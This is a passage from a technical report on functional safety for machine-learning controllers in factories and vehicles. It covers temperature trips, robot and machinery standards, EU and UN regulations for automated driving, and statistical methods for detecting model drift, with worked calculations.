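The trip protects people from fire and the barrel from overheating, whatever the model does, but it does not protect the product. The flow figures from Previdi and colleagues imply that an error of 5 °C would push the flow far outside the 5% tolerance, and the trip point is another 45 °C above that. Lowering the trip point to 206 °C wouldn't solve this, because normal fluctuations would then keep stopping the line. The product needs its own protection, such as a thickness gauge with an alarm and a recipe that the PID loops can use instead of the model's setpoints.

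The trip doesn't protect output either. If the model causes two trips a week and each stops the plant for an hour, the plant loses about 100 hours of production a year, even though no one was in danger.

A high-temperature trip protects even the equipment only partly, because it does not act when the plastic is too cold. Protection against that fault requires a pressure trip or an interlock that keeps the screw from turning below a minimum temperature. The trip point also has to suit the material. PVC can decompose and give off hydrogen chloride at temperatures that are normal for polypropylene, so a trip point of 250 °C would be far too high for it.

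The main advantage of the arrangement is that the plant can retrain the model without repeating the analysis of the trip, as long as the new version doesn't trigger it more often. With one demand every two years and a failure probability of 0.00175, an unprotected overheating event happens about once in 1,140 years. If a new version causes one demand a year, the interval falls to about 570 years and the plant misses its target, even with the same trip. The plant therefore has to count how often the trip activates and investigate any increase.

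### Industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the specific standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. ISO 10218 takes precedence over more general machine safety standards where they conflict. The 2025 edition has more detailed functional safety requirements, which follow the current versions of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. It also includes cybersecurity requirements, classes of robots, and rules for people and robots working together.

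Those rules come largely from ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016 that limits force, pressure and speed during contact or close work. Another way to protect people is to keep a minimum distance between them and the robot. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, a scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the arm needs another 0.4 seconds to stop, during which it can move 0.3 m closer. The robot must begin to stop when the person is at least

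1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.3 = 1.1 m

away, plus a margin for measurement error. This calculation works for any method of planning the robot's path. A learned model can choose the movements as long as a conventional safety function limits the arm's speed and can stop it. If the model itself has to detect the person, it becomes part of the safety function, with all the difficulties of the hand-recognition camera.

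Conventional limits don't cover everything a robot controlled by a learned model might do. A contact force that is harmless with a rounded gripper can cause a serious cut if the robot is holding a knife. A fixed program handles the objects that the integrator assessed, but a model that can pick up unfamiliar objects may introduce new hazards after installation. The integrator has to restrict which objects the robot can pick up or assess the most dangerous one it could encounter.

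According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of the standard also excludes some applications, including those with mobile platforms, explosive atmospheres and extreme climates. Many humanoid robots fall over when their motors lose power, so an ordinary stop may not be safe.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. From 20 January 2027, the main EU law for factory machines will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines that companies build for their own use as well as machines for sale. It does not cover cars and lorries, which have their own approval rules.

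The regulation sets safety goals and leaves most technical details to standards. Harmonised standards are those the EU has officially listed for this purpose, and a manufacturer who follows one can presume that the machine meets the requirements it covers. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 was a harmonised standard. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition is an international document that Europe is not required to adopt, so a robot manufacturer should check that the EU has listed it before relying on it.

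Several requirements for control systems directly affect learned models. Faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that creates a hazard, including during any learning phase. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space and remain correctable at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The machine must also log the versions of any safety software uploaded after the sale and keep that log for five years.

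Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves before selling them. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of products that a third party must assess. Two of them cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, either in a separate component or built into a machine. If the system is built in, the third party has to assess only that system. The regulation reserves this treatment for serious risks with an additional problem, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology, both of which apply to learned safety functions.

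It is less clear which models count as self-evolving, because the regulation doesn't define the term. Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether it covers only models that keep learning in use or also the much more common ones that are trained before the sale and then stay fixed. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), takes the broad view that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need third-party certification. The regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow view. Its rules on risk assessment refer to hazards that arise over the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a fixed model does not evolve after the sale.

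The difference between the two readings may be small in practice for the camera that detects hands. Devices that detect people are on a separate list. According to Gowling WLG, manufacturers of devices on that list can avoid third-party assessment only by fully applying harmonised standards. As long as those standards don't cover learned models, a manufacturer would probably need an outside assessor under either reading. The firm also reports that the British government intends to introduce similar rules.

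### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally applied a second set of rules to the same machines. It classifies an AI system in a product as high-risk if the system is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. Its requirements for such systems include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and the reporting of serious incidents.

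On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of these duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

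The argument for the change is that it avoids duplicate assessments. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine.

In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the change replaces clear legal duties with rules that nobody has written yet. It gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record that could show why. The ETUC argues that standards cannot fill the gap because they can explain a legal duty but cannot create one. It adds that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The preamble to the European Union's own text supports this point by listing provisions that let companies assess AI risks within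 their existing risk and quality management.

The ETUC's claim of a two-year gap is weaker. The duties for AI in machinery had not begun to apply, and the same regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed under the AI Act. The move itself therefore delays the duties for machinery only if the Commission misses its deadline. The Machinery Regulation also has some rules that cover AI, and its duty to record safety decisions would apply to the forklift's brake from January 2027 if the brake counts as self-evolving. However, its control-system rules contain no counterpart to the AI Act's requirements for training data, which matter most for a brake that fails to recognise people. Whether the ETUC's concern is justified will depend largely on how fully the delegated acts reproduce those requirements.

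The ETUC also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". The current definition would still include the forklift's brake, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. AI that only optimises performance or controls quality does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The wording does not specify whether to judge the learned setpoint controller with the temperature trip in place, when a wrong setpoint mainly produces bad pipe, or without the trip, when it could start a fire. Extruders are not on the Machinery Regulation's lists for stricter assessment, so even as a safety component, the controller would probably count as high-risk only if it were also self-evolving.

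## Standards and laws for automated vehicles

An extruder is usually safe once its power is off, but a car on a motorway must keep steering, braking and monitoring traffic until it has stopped. Standards and approval rules for cars and lorries therefore have to address a problem that is rare in factories.

How much a person has to do depends on the level of automation, which the engineering association SAE International grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system needs no driver in the places and conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

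### Three reasons for missing a pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving toward a low evening sun and its camera-based detector misses a woman crossing the street. The cause of the miss determines which standard applies.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's hardware and software, such as a failed exposure chip that could turn every camera image white. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could keep control. The three ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For ASIL D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For the failed exposure chip, a suitable measure would be a check that reports a fault when the images stay white.

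The controllability rating makes the driver part of the safety concept. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses a lane-keeping system as an example. No driver could correct the system if it turned the wheel with extreme force, so preventing this is an ASIL D task. A simple limit on the steering force is enough, and it needs no camera. The driver can correct a gentler drift out of the lane, so a failure rate such as one per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and field tests can demonstrate it. At Level 3, the driver may not be watching, so the parts that detect and respond to danger have to be much more reliable.

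The detector may also miss the woman because glare hides her, even though the camera and software work as designed. ISO 26262 does not address this failure, because it covers only departures from the specified behaviour and treats that behaviour as safe. Werling and colleagues point out that it covers potholes only if somebody has specified that the car must respond to them. Under the standard, engineers are also expected to fix every error they find, which is impossible for perception because no current system can locate every pedestrian within 50 m to an accuracy of one metre.

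ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but still performs inadequately. Engineers look for situations the system cannot handle, change the design, test it again, and keep looking after the car is on sale. If the system cannot handle low sun, for example, they could add a radar, make the car slow down in glare, or exclude such conditions from the operating domain.

If the detector is a learned model, engineers also have to find out why glare defeats it. The training data may contain few images with low sun, or the people who labelled the images may have been unable to see pedestrians in the glare and marked the road as empty, so the model learned to do the same. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this kind of analysis.

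### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both older standards to AI in series-production vehicles. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a learned engine controller. The list below gives its main areas, with invented examples for the pedestrian detector.

| Area | Example for low sun |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements on the AI element | Detect an adult at 50 m in 99.9% of encounters when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon |
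| Data | Include every sun angle on wet and dry roads, and use laser measurements to label people whom the glare hides |
| Architecture | Combine the camera with other sensors, and slow down when glare covers much of the image |
| Testing | Test the model on recorded images, then the whole system in simulation and on a track at dusk |
| Assurance argument | Explain why the evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable, and state assumptions such as how often low sun occurs |
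| Monitoring in use | Collect missed detections from cars on the road, then retrain, revalidate and seek approval again if necessary |

The document contains no limits like the 99.9% in the first row. According to ISO, AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. Each manufacturer has to justify the remaining risk in its own system. This is reasonable for a new field, but two manufacturers can follow the same document and end up with very different error rates.

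ISO already plans to revise it. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. One annex applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

### From vehicle risk to component limits

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. ISO 21448 suggests such a division for Level 3 and above, but they find it vague about how to do it. Although vehicle-level risk analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, an engineer who needs an error-rate limit for the pedestrian detector still has no method for deriving one.

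One method comes from the development of BMW's first Level 3 system. It describes the errors of each component with probabilities, whether or not the component is a learned model. Engineers list the dangerous scenarios, design a system with redundant parts and measure how often each part fails in each scenario. They then run many simulations with random conditions and errors, drawn in proportions estimated from the measurements. They estimate the risk from the simulation results, the frequency of each scenario and the severity of the collisions. A sensitivity analysis shows which measurements affect the estimate most, and therefore where more data would help.

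The paper's example is a car with a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and a radar that brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the calculation converts k misses in n encounters into a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

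p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and low sun can make them fail together. If glare makes the camera and the lidar miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, the car fails at least that often, which is about nine times the calculated rate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such shared miss. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate study of dependent failures. The framework's application so far has also been fairly easy, because the BMW system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

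### One failure per 10,000 hours

In September 2026, China announced that it would lead the development of an international standard with numerical limits for AI in automated vehicles. According to CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Chinese and American experts jointly head the project, with specialists from Germany, France and Japan also involved. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, called the failure rate one of the most important measures and gave a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this limit among the AI subsystems and scenarios, the step that Werling and colleagues found missing.

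Li did not define an incident, and the limit could be lax or extremely strict depending on the definition. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day reaches 10,000 hours every day, so the limit would allow it one incident per day. That is far too many if an incident is a crash with injuries, but it may be tolerable if an incident is an unplanned stop at the roadside. If an incident is a pedestrian missed in a single camera image, the limit would allow a camera that takes ten images a second one miss in 360 million images, and no detector comes close to that.

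The plan to divide the limit among subsystems suggests a meaning between these extremes, such as a failure of the driving system that a backup may still handle. If the backup handled 999 out of 1,000 such failures, one unhandled failure would remain per 10 million hours. Under this reading, the limit is ten times stricter than that for the lane-keeping system, whose driver acts as the backup. The ASIL D target is 10,000 times stricter than the Chinese limit, but it counts only dangerous hardware failures, so the comparison does not show that the Chinese limit is too loose.

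Suppose engineers divide the limit by giving perception half of it, or 0.5 failures per 10,000 hours, and assign a tenth of that share to low sun. If the sun is low for 2% of the driving time, or 200 of the 10,000 hours, the system is allowed 0.05 failures in those 200 hours, or one in 4,000 hours of low-sun driving. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 12,000 hours of low-sun driving without a failure to support this rate.

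Such a division also needs components that engineers can test separately. Networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands have no separate pedestrian detector that could be given a limit. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group on automated driving consider whether these systems need their own requirements. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation, Japan's reasons include that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find.

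### Legal duties when the system cannot drive

Alongside these standards, several countries have binding rules for when an automated vehicle can't continue. The rules aim to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place.

UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to automated lane-keeping systems, a type of Level 3 system for motorways. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the prompt, or at once after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

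At 130 km/h, or 36 m/s, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at this rate travels

36 × 10 + 36² / (2 × 4) = 522 m

before it stops, which takes 19 seconds in all. For this whole distance, the car must stay on the road and avoid other vehicles without help from the driver. If it asked for help because low sun had blinded its camera, it has to do this with its other sensors.

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving more broadly, including vehicles without a driver. The UN's vehicle regulation forum approved it in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to enter into force about a month later. However, the United Nations' (2026) formal notice of 30 July gives participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

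Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, record safety-relevant data and monitor its vehicles in use. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the regulation relies more on such evidence than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

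The regulation separates systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security company Autocrypt, explains that the first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must reach the minimal risk condition, which the UN calls a mitigated risk condition.

The requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this state, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The document's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

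These outcomes differ greatly in risk. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in October 2025 in which a car with driver assistance failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane and hit it from behind, killing a family of three. The official investigation mainly blamed the driver's inattention and over-reliance on the system. An automated car that stops in its lane could become a similar obstacle. But Regulation 185 does not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, as SAE pointed out in a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place. In September 2026, Britain listed the definition of the minimal risk condition and the duties that follow it among the open questions for the next phase of work.

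China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about how a vehicle must stop. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and should stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. The driver must still be able to intervene, and the system can be used again only after the car is restarted. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) adds that Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Automated parking is exempt.

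The United States has no comparable federal approval, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes part in a global technical regulation that accompanies Regulation 185, but this has no legal force until a country adopts it into its own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country may also decide that it cannot adopt the regulation, if it gives the reason in writing. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and comments on an update are open until July 2027. Some states, however, including Nevada and Texas, require driverless vehicles to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails.

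### Fallbacks in vehicles and plants

Laws and standards for factory machines mainly require that a failure does not cause harm. On the extrusion line, the temperature trip prevents harm by cutting the heater power. It doesn't need to recognise anything or choose a path, and it works whether or not an operator is present. A vehicle's fallback has to drive, even if only for 19 seconds, so it needs working sensors, steering and brakes. Level 3 rules also give a person a formal role in the fallback, so China requires the car to monitor the driver.

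Retraining a plant's setpoint model leaves its temperature trip unchanged, but if a car uses the same learned perception for normal driving and for its emergency stop, retraining that perception changes both. A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version of the system that needs to be validated again.

Neither the vehicle rules nor the plant rules require operation to continue. A robotaxi company can meet its fallback duty by parking every car safely when the sun is low, and a pipe factory can meet its duty by leaving the extruder off. An owner who wants to keep operating until a corrected model arrives needs a fallback that can do more than the law requires.

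## How drift is detected, and how long detection takes

A fallback controller helps only once somebody knows that the learned model has become unreliable. Detection time depends mostly on which signal the plant watches. The most direct evidence, a measurement of the finished product, often arrives last. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers watch for changes in the model's inputs and outputs instead.

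| Signal | What it needs | What it misses | Typical delay on an extrusion line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distributions | Training data and recent readings | Changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs | Minutes to hours, until there are enough readings |
| Model uncertainty | A model that estimates its uncertainty | The same changes, and confident errors | Seconds to hours |
| Physical consistency | A physical limit or an independent measurement | Errors that are physically plausible | Seconds to an hour |
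| Measured errors | The true result for some of the product | Faults in products that nobody tests | Minutes with a thickness gauge, days with a laboratory, months with customer complaints |

### Comparing inputs with the training data

The Population Stability Index (PSI) is a common measure of how far a model's inputs have moved. Engineers divide the range of a reading into bins and compare the share of readings in each bin:

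PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Here e is the expected share, from the training data, and a is the actual share in recent data. Suppose half of the barrel temperatures in the training data were below 200 °C and half above. This week, 30% are below and 70% above:

(0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3 / 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.102 + 0.067 = 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more means a significant change that requires action. The temperatures would therefore have changed moderately. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that these limits have no statistical justification, because the PSI also depends on the number of readings and bins. If nothing has changed, and the two samples contain n and m independent readings in r bins, then

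nm / (n + m) · PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. With two bins, chance alone pushes this quantity above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 20 readings in each sample, a PSI of 0.17 gives 1.7, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 readings in each, it gives 85, and chance is practically ruled out. With ten bins and 100 readings in each sample, the PSI averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

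The calculation assumes independent readings, but readings from a machine rarely are. A barrel temperature logged every second hardly changes from one reading to the next, so 1,000 readings may contain little more information than 20. A plant with many sensors also gets more false alarms. If each of 50 sensors has a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, the plant can expect two or three a day. Ba applies a standard correction that makes the test stricter as the number of inputs grows.

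A single nearly empty bin can also dominate the PSI, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. A bin that grows from 0.5% to 5% of the readings adds 0.10, and if a bin is empty in one sample, the PSI has no finite value. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares old and new readings without sorting them into bins. For every value, it compares the share of old readings at or below that value with the share of new ones, and the result is the largest gap. If 40% of the training temperatures were at or below 195 °C and only 15% of recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.25. A large gap is unlikely to be chance if both samples are large. The test works for any shape of distribution but needs many samples, as *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection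 in Wireless Networks* (2025) points out. It also examines one variable at a time, so temperature and pressure can each pass even if they used to rise together and now move in opposite directions.

More complex tests compare all the variables at once, but they don't always work better. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared four detectors in simulated daily monitoring. The KS test raised few false alarms and detected drift on up to 90% of the days when drift was present. A detector that trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new reached at most 46%, and maximum mean discrepancy detected almost nothing with its default settings. However, the simulated drift affected single variables, which suits the KS test.

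### Harmless changes and hidden ones

A change in the inputs may not cause errors. Suppose a model rejects welds narrower than 3 mm, and the average weld grows from 5 to 6 mm. The KS test raises an alarm, although the model still classifies every weld correctly. To avoid such alarms, *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes a method that tracks where new samples lie relative to the classifier's decision boundary. The method would raise an alarm if a growing number of welds were close to 3 mm, but welds far above 3 mm would have little effect.

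Drift is more dangerous when the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes but the distribution of the inputs doesn't, because no test on the inputs can detect it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. Any such test computes a number from the inputs, so if their distribution is unchanged, so is the distribution of that number.

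Control loops make this case more likely. When a new lot of pellets changes the flow, the PID loops still hold the barrel temperature and melt pressure at their setpoints, so the population stability index (PSI) stays close to zero. The change shows up in the inputs only if it also affects another reading, such as the screw speed needed to hold the pressure.

### Uncertainty and physical checks

Model uncertainty has the same limitation, because a model computes it from the same inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) examines models that rank company shares and proves that when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no combination of the models' uncertainty scores detects the change better than chance. Uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar inputs, although Jourdan and colleagues found that many models' confidence scores stayed high as their accuracy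 fell.

Conformal prediction estimates a model's uncertainty from its past errors. If 90% of the model's errors on held-out batches were smaller than 2 units, a prediction of 50 becomes an interval from 48 to 52. Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026) use such intervals in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* to check whether a planned batch is likely to stay within its control limits. The intervals contain 90% of the true values only if new batches resemble the old ones. If laboratory results start to fall outside the intervals more often, the model has probably drifted, but to notice this the plant has to rely on measured results again.

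Physical checks use knowledge that did not come from the training data. A heavy steel barrel can't warm by ten degrees in a second, so a thermocouple that shows such a jump is faulty. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, compares each jump with the fastest change the process allows. In simulations, the program correctly identified the sensor as the cause of 99.1% of sudden offsets with this check and none without it.

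Conservation laws can reveal a changed relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. Over an hour, the weight of pellets leaving the hopper must nearly equal the weight of pipe produced. If the hopper scale shows 110 kg for that hour and the model predicted 100 kg, either the scale or the model is wrong, even if every temperature looks normal. This check is too slow to show short fluctuations, and it misses any fault that leaves the total weight unchanged.

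### Waiting for the true result

A thickness gauge next to the line can show a model's error within minutes, but many properties take much longer to measure. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes process plants that do not measure quality or concentration continuously, where new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days. Slow production can add to the delay. The product Gao and colleagues studied is made in three or four batches a week, so ten new results take about three weeks. In one of their examples, predictions were accurate from July to December, then gradually worsened from January to May.

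Some tests destroy the product. To measure the pressure at which a pipe bursts, a technician has to burst it, so the plant can test only a small sample. If a new material makes 2% of the pipes too weak and the technician bursts five a day, the first weak one turns up after ten days on average.

Defects found by customers can take months to appear, and they only reveal cases where the model accepted a bad part, such as one with a faulty weld. The plant has to inspect some of the rejected parts to find good ones that the model rejected by mistake.

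*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes drift detection as running on two clocks. Input checks use current data, while every accuracy figure lags by the time it takes to obtain the true results. If a laboratory needs two days to return results, Wednesday's accuracy figure describes Monday's production.

An overall error rate can also hide drift on one machine. If ten machines share a model and the error rate on one of them rises from 2% to 12%, the average rises only from 2% to 3%. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses this problem for plants that have few measured results and must choose which parts to test.

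### False alarms against delay

Even when measurements arrive promptly, one bad result may be due to chance. A plant that waits for more evidence has fewer false alarms but makes more scrap.

Suppose a gauge checks the model's thickness prediction once an hour. A basic control chart raises an alarm when a single error is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, such a chart gives a false alarm every 370 samples on average and takes 44 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations:

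S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

In this formula, z is the latest deviation, measured in standard deviations, and a second sum tracks deviations in the other direction. With an alarm threshold of 5, false alarms are 465 samples apart and the same shift takes about 10 samples to detect. The CUSUM chart therefore gives fewer false alarms and detects a shift of this size sooner.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer but increases the detection delay only in proportion to the threshold, as *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) explains. If the threshold rises from 5 to 8, the time between false alarms grows by a factor of roughly e³, or 20. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 per sample on average, so reaching the higher threshold takes six more samples.

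Now suppose that the material changes once a month and that each false alarm costs €1,000 in lost production and checks. The better threshold depends on the cost of the scrap:

| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per month | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Detection delay | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Monthly cost if an hour of drift costs €300 | €4,700 | €5,000 |
| Monthly cost if an hour of drift costs €100 | €2,600 | €1,700 |

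Eliminating false alarms is not always best, because it can delay detection. *KAISEN* (2026) makes this point about medical models. In a small test, raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations eliminated false alarms but increased the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods, during which a degraded model would have kept assessing patients. A delay of several hours is too long for a robot arm or a car, whose monitors may have to switch controllers within milliseconds.

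Detectors raise far more false alarms on real machines than these calculations suggest, because the machines' normal operation varies. Klymenko tested three detectors on recordings from a water-circulation rig in which experimenters had deliberately disturbed the valves and pumps. A simple CUSUM detector took a median of 5 seconds to detect a disturbance but raised about 180 false alarms an hour. Klymenko's own method took 15 seconds and raised 46 false alarms an hour, and a test against the recent average took 35 seconds and raised 11. Even the last would interrupt an operator almost 90 times in an eight-hour shift. Many of the false alarms from Klymenko's method came from real changes in the rig that the dataset did not label as anomalies.

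A detector that monitors a model's errors can miss drift if the model keeps learning during operation. Suppose drift raises the error rate enough to add 0.15 to a cumulative sum (CUSUM) for each part, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 10. That would take 67 parts. If the model adapts after 40, the sum only reaches 6 before it starts to fall. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) shows that an alarm after the model has adapted gives no information about when the change happened. The missed alarm matters because the model may have adapted to a fault.

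### Faults that look like drift

If an inspection camera's bracket comes loose, every image tilts and the model's accuracy falls. Retraining on the tilted images restores accuracy but hides the fault. The camera can keep moving, and the model loses accuracy again when a technician tightens the bracket. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore call adapting to corrupted data an error, and they treat such data separately in their rule for when to retrain, alert or roll back.

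A single sensor often can't show whether the process or the sensor has changed. In simplified form, its reading is

y = x + b + noise

where x is the true value and b is the sensor's error. If the reading slowly rises by three degrees, x or b may have risen, and the data look exactly the same. Klymenko proves that no test on this reading alone can separate the two, as long as the process could plausibly change that fast.

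A second measurement can distinguish sensor drift from a real change in the process. If a level sensor shows a tank filling but flow meters show no net inflow, the level sensor is drifting. In Klymenko's simulations, the program with one channel correctly attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the sensor. When it had a second channel that measured the rate of change, it correctly attributed 198 of 213. The simulated second channel was accurate and unaffected by the sensor fault, which a real plant would have to ensure. On recorded industrial signals with added faults and no second channel, the program detected 81% of all events and correctly identified the cause of 84% of those.

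A plant can also run a simpler check by showing the inspection camera the same known-good circuit board every morning. Since the board has not changed, a sudden rejection means that the camera, the lighting or the model has. Maintenance records may explain why the change happened when it did. The method in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* uses a large language model to read shift logs and maintenance records alongside process signals, and it makes a smaller correction or none when these sources conflict.

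Diagnosis becomes harder when people, AI and conventional controllers share a task. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,918 recorded sequences for this problem. Each sequence is a demonstration of a household task with one disturbance added, such as a moved object, a misidentified object, a faulty decision, a new rule or a human takeover. In one sequence, a rule locks the fridge at step 13, but the effect only appears at step 20, when the agent tries to use the fridge. Models had to identify the affected part of the system, who or what was responsible, the mechanism and the step where the disturbance began.

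The model found the exact starting step in 22% of cases without a data field that recorded changes made by the program that added the disturbance. Including that field raised the figure to a misleading 98%. Also without the field, the best models scored about 0.76 for the affected part, 0.87 for the responsible party and 0.51 for the mechanism, where 1 is perfect. Simple logistic regression came close to these scores.

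When the models misidentified the affected part, they usually confused a change in the surroundings with an error in observing them, which is similar to confusing a process change with a sensor fault. The benchmark tests diagnosis after the event, since the models receive the whole sequence. Nobody has tested whether the results transfer to industrial control.

### When drift should trigger action

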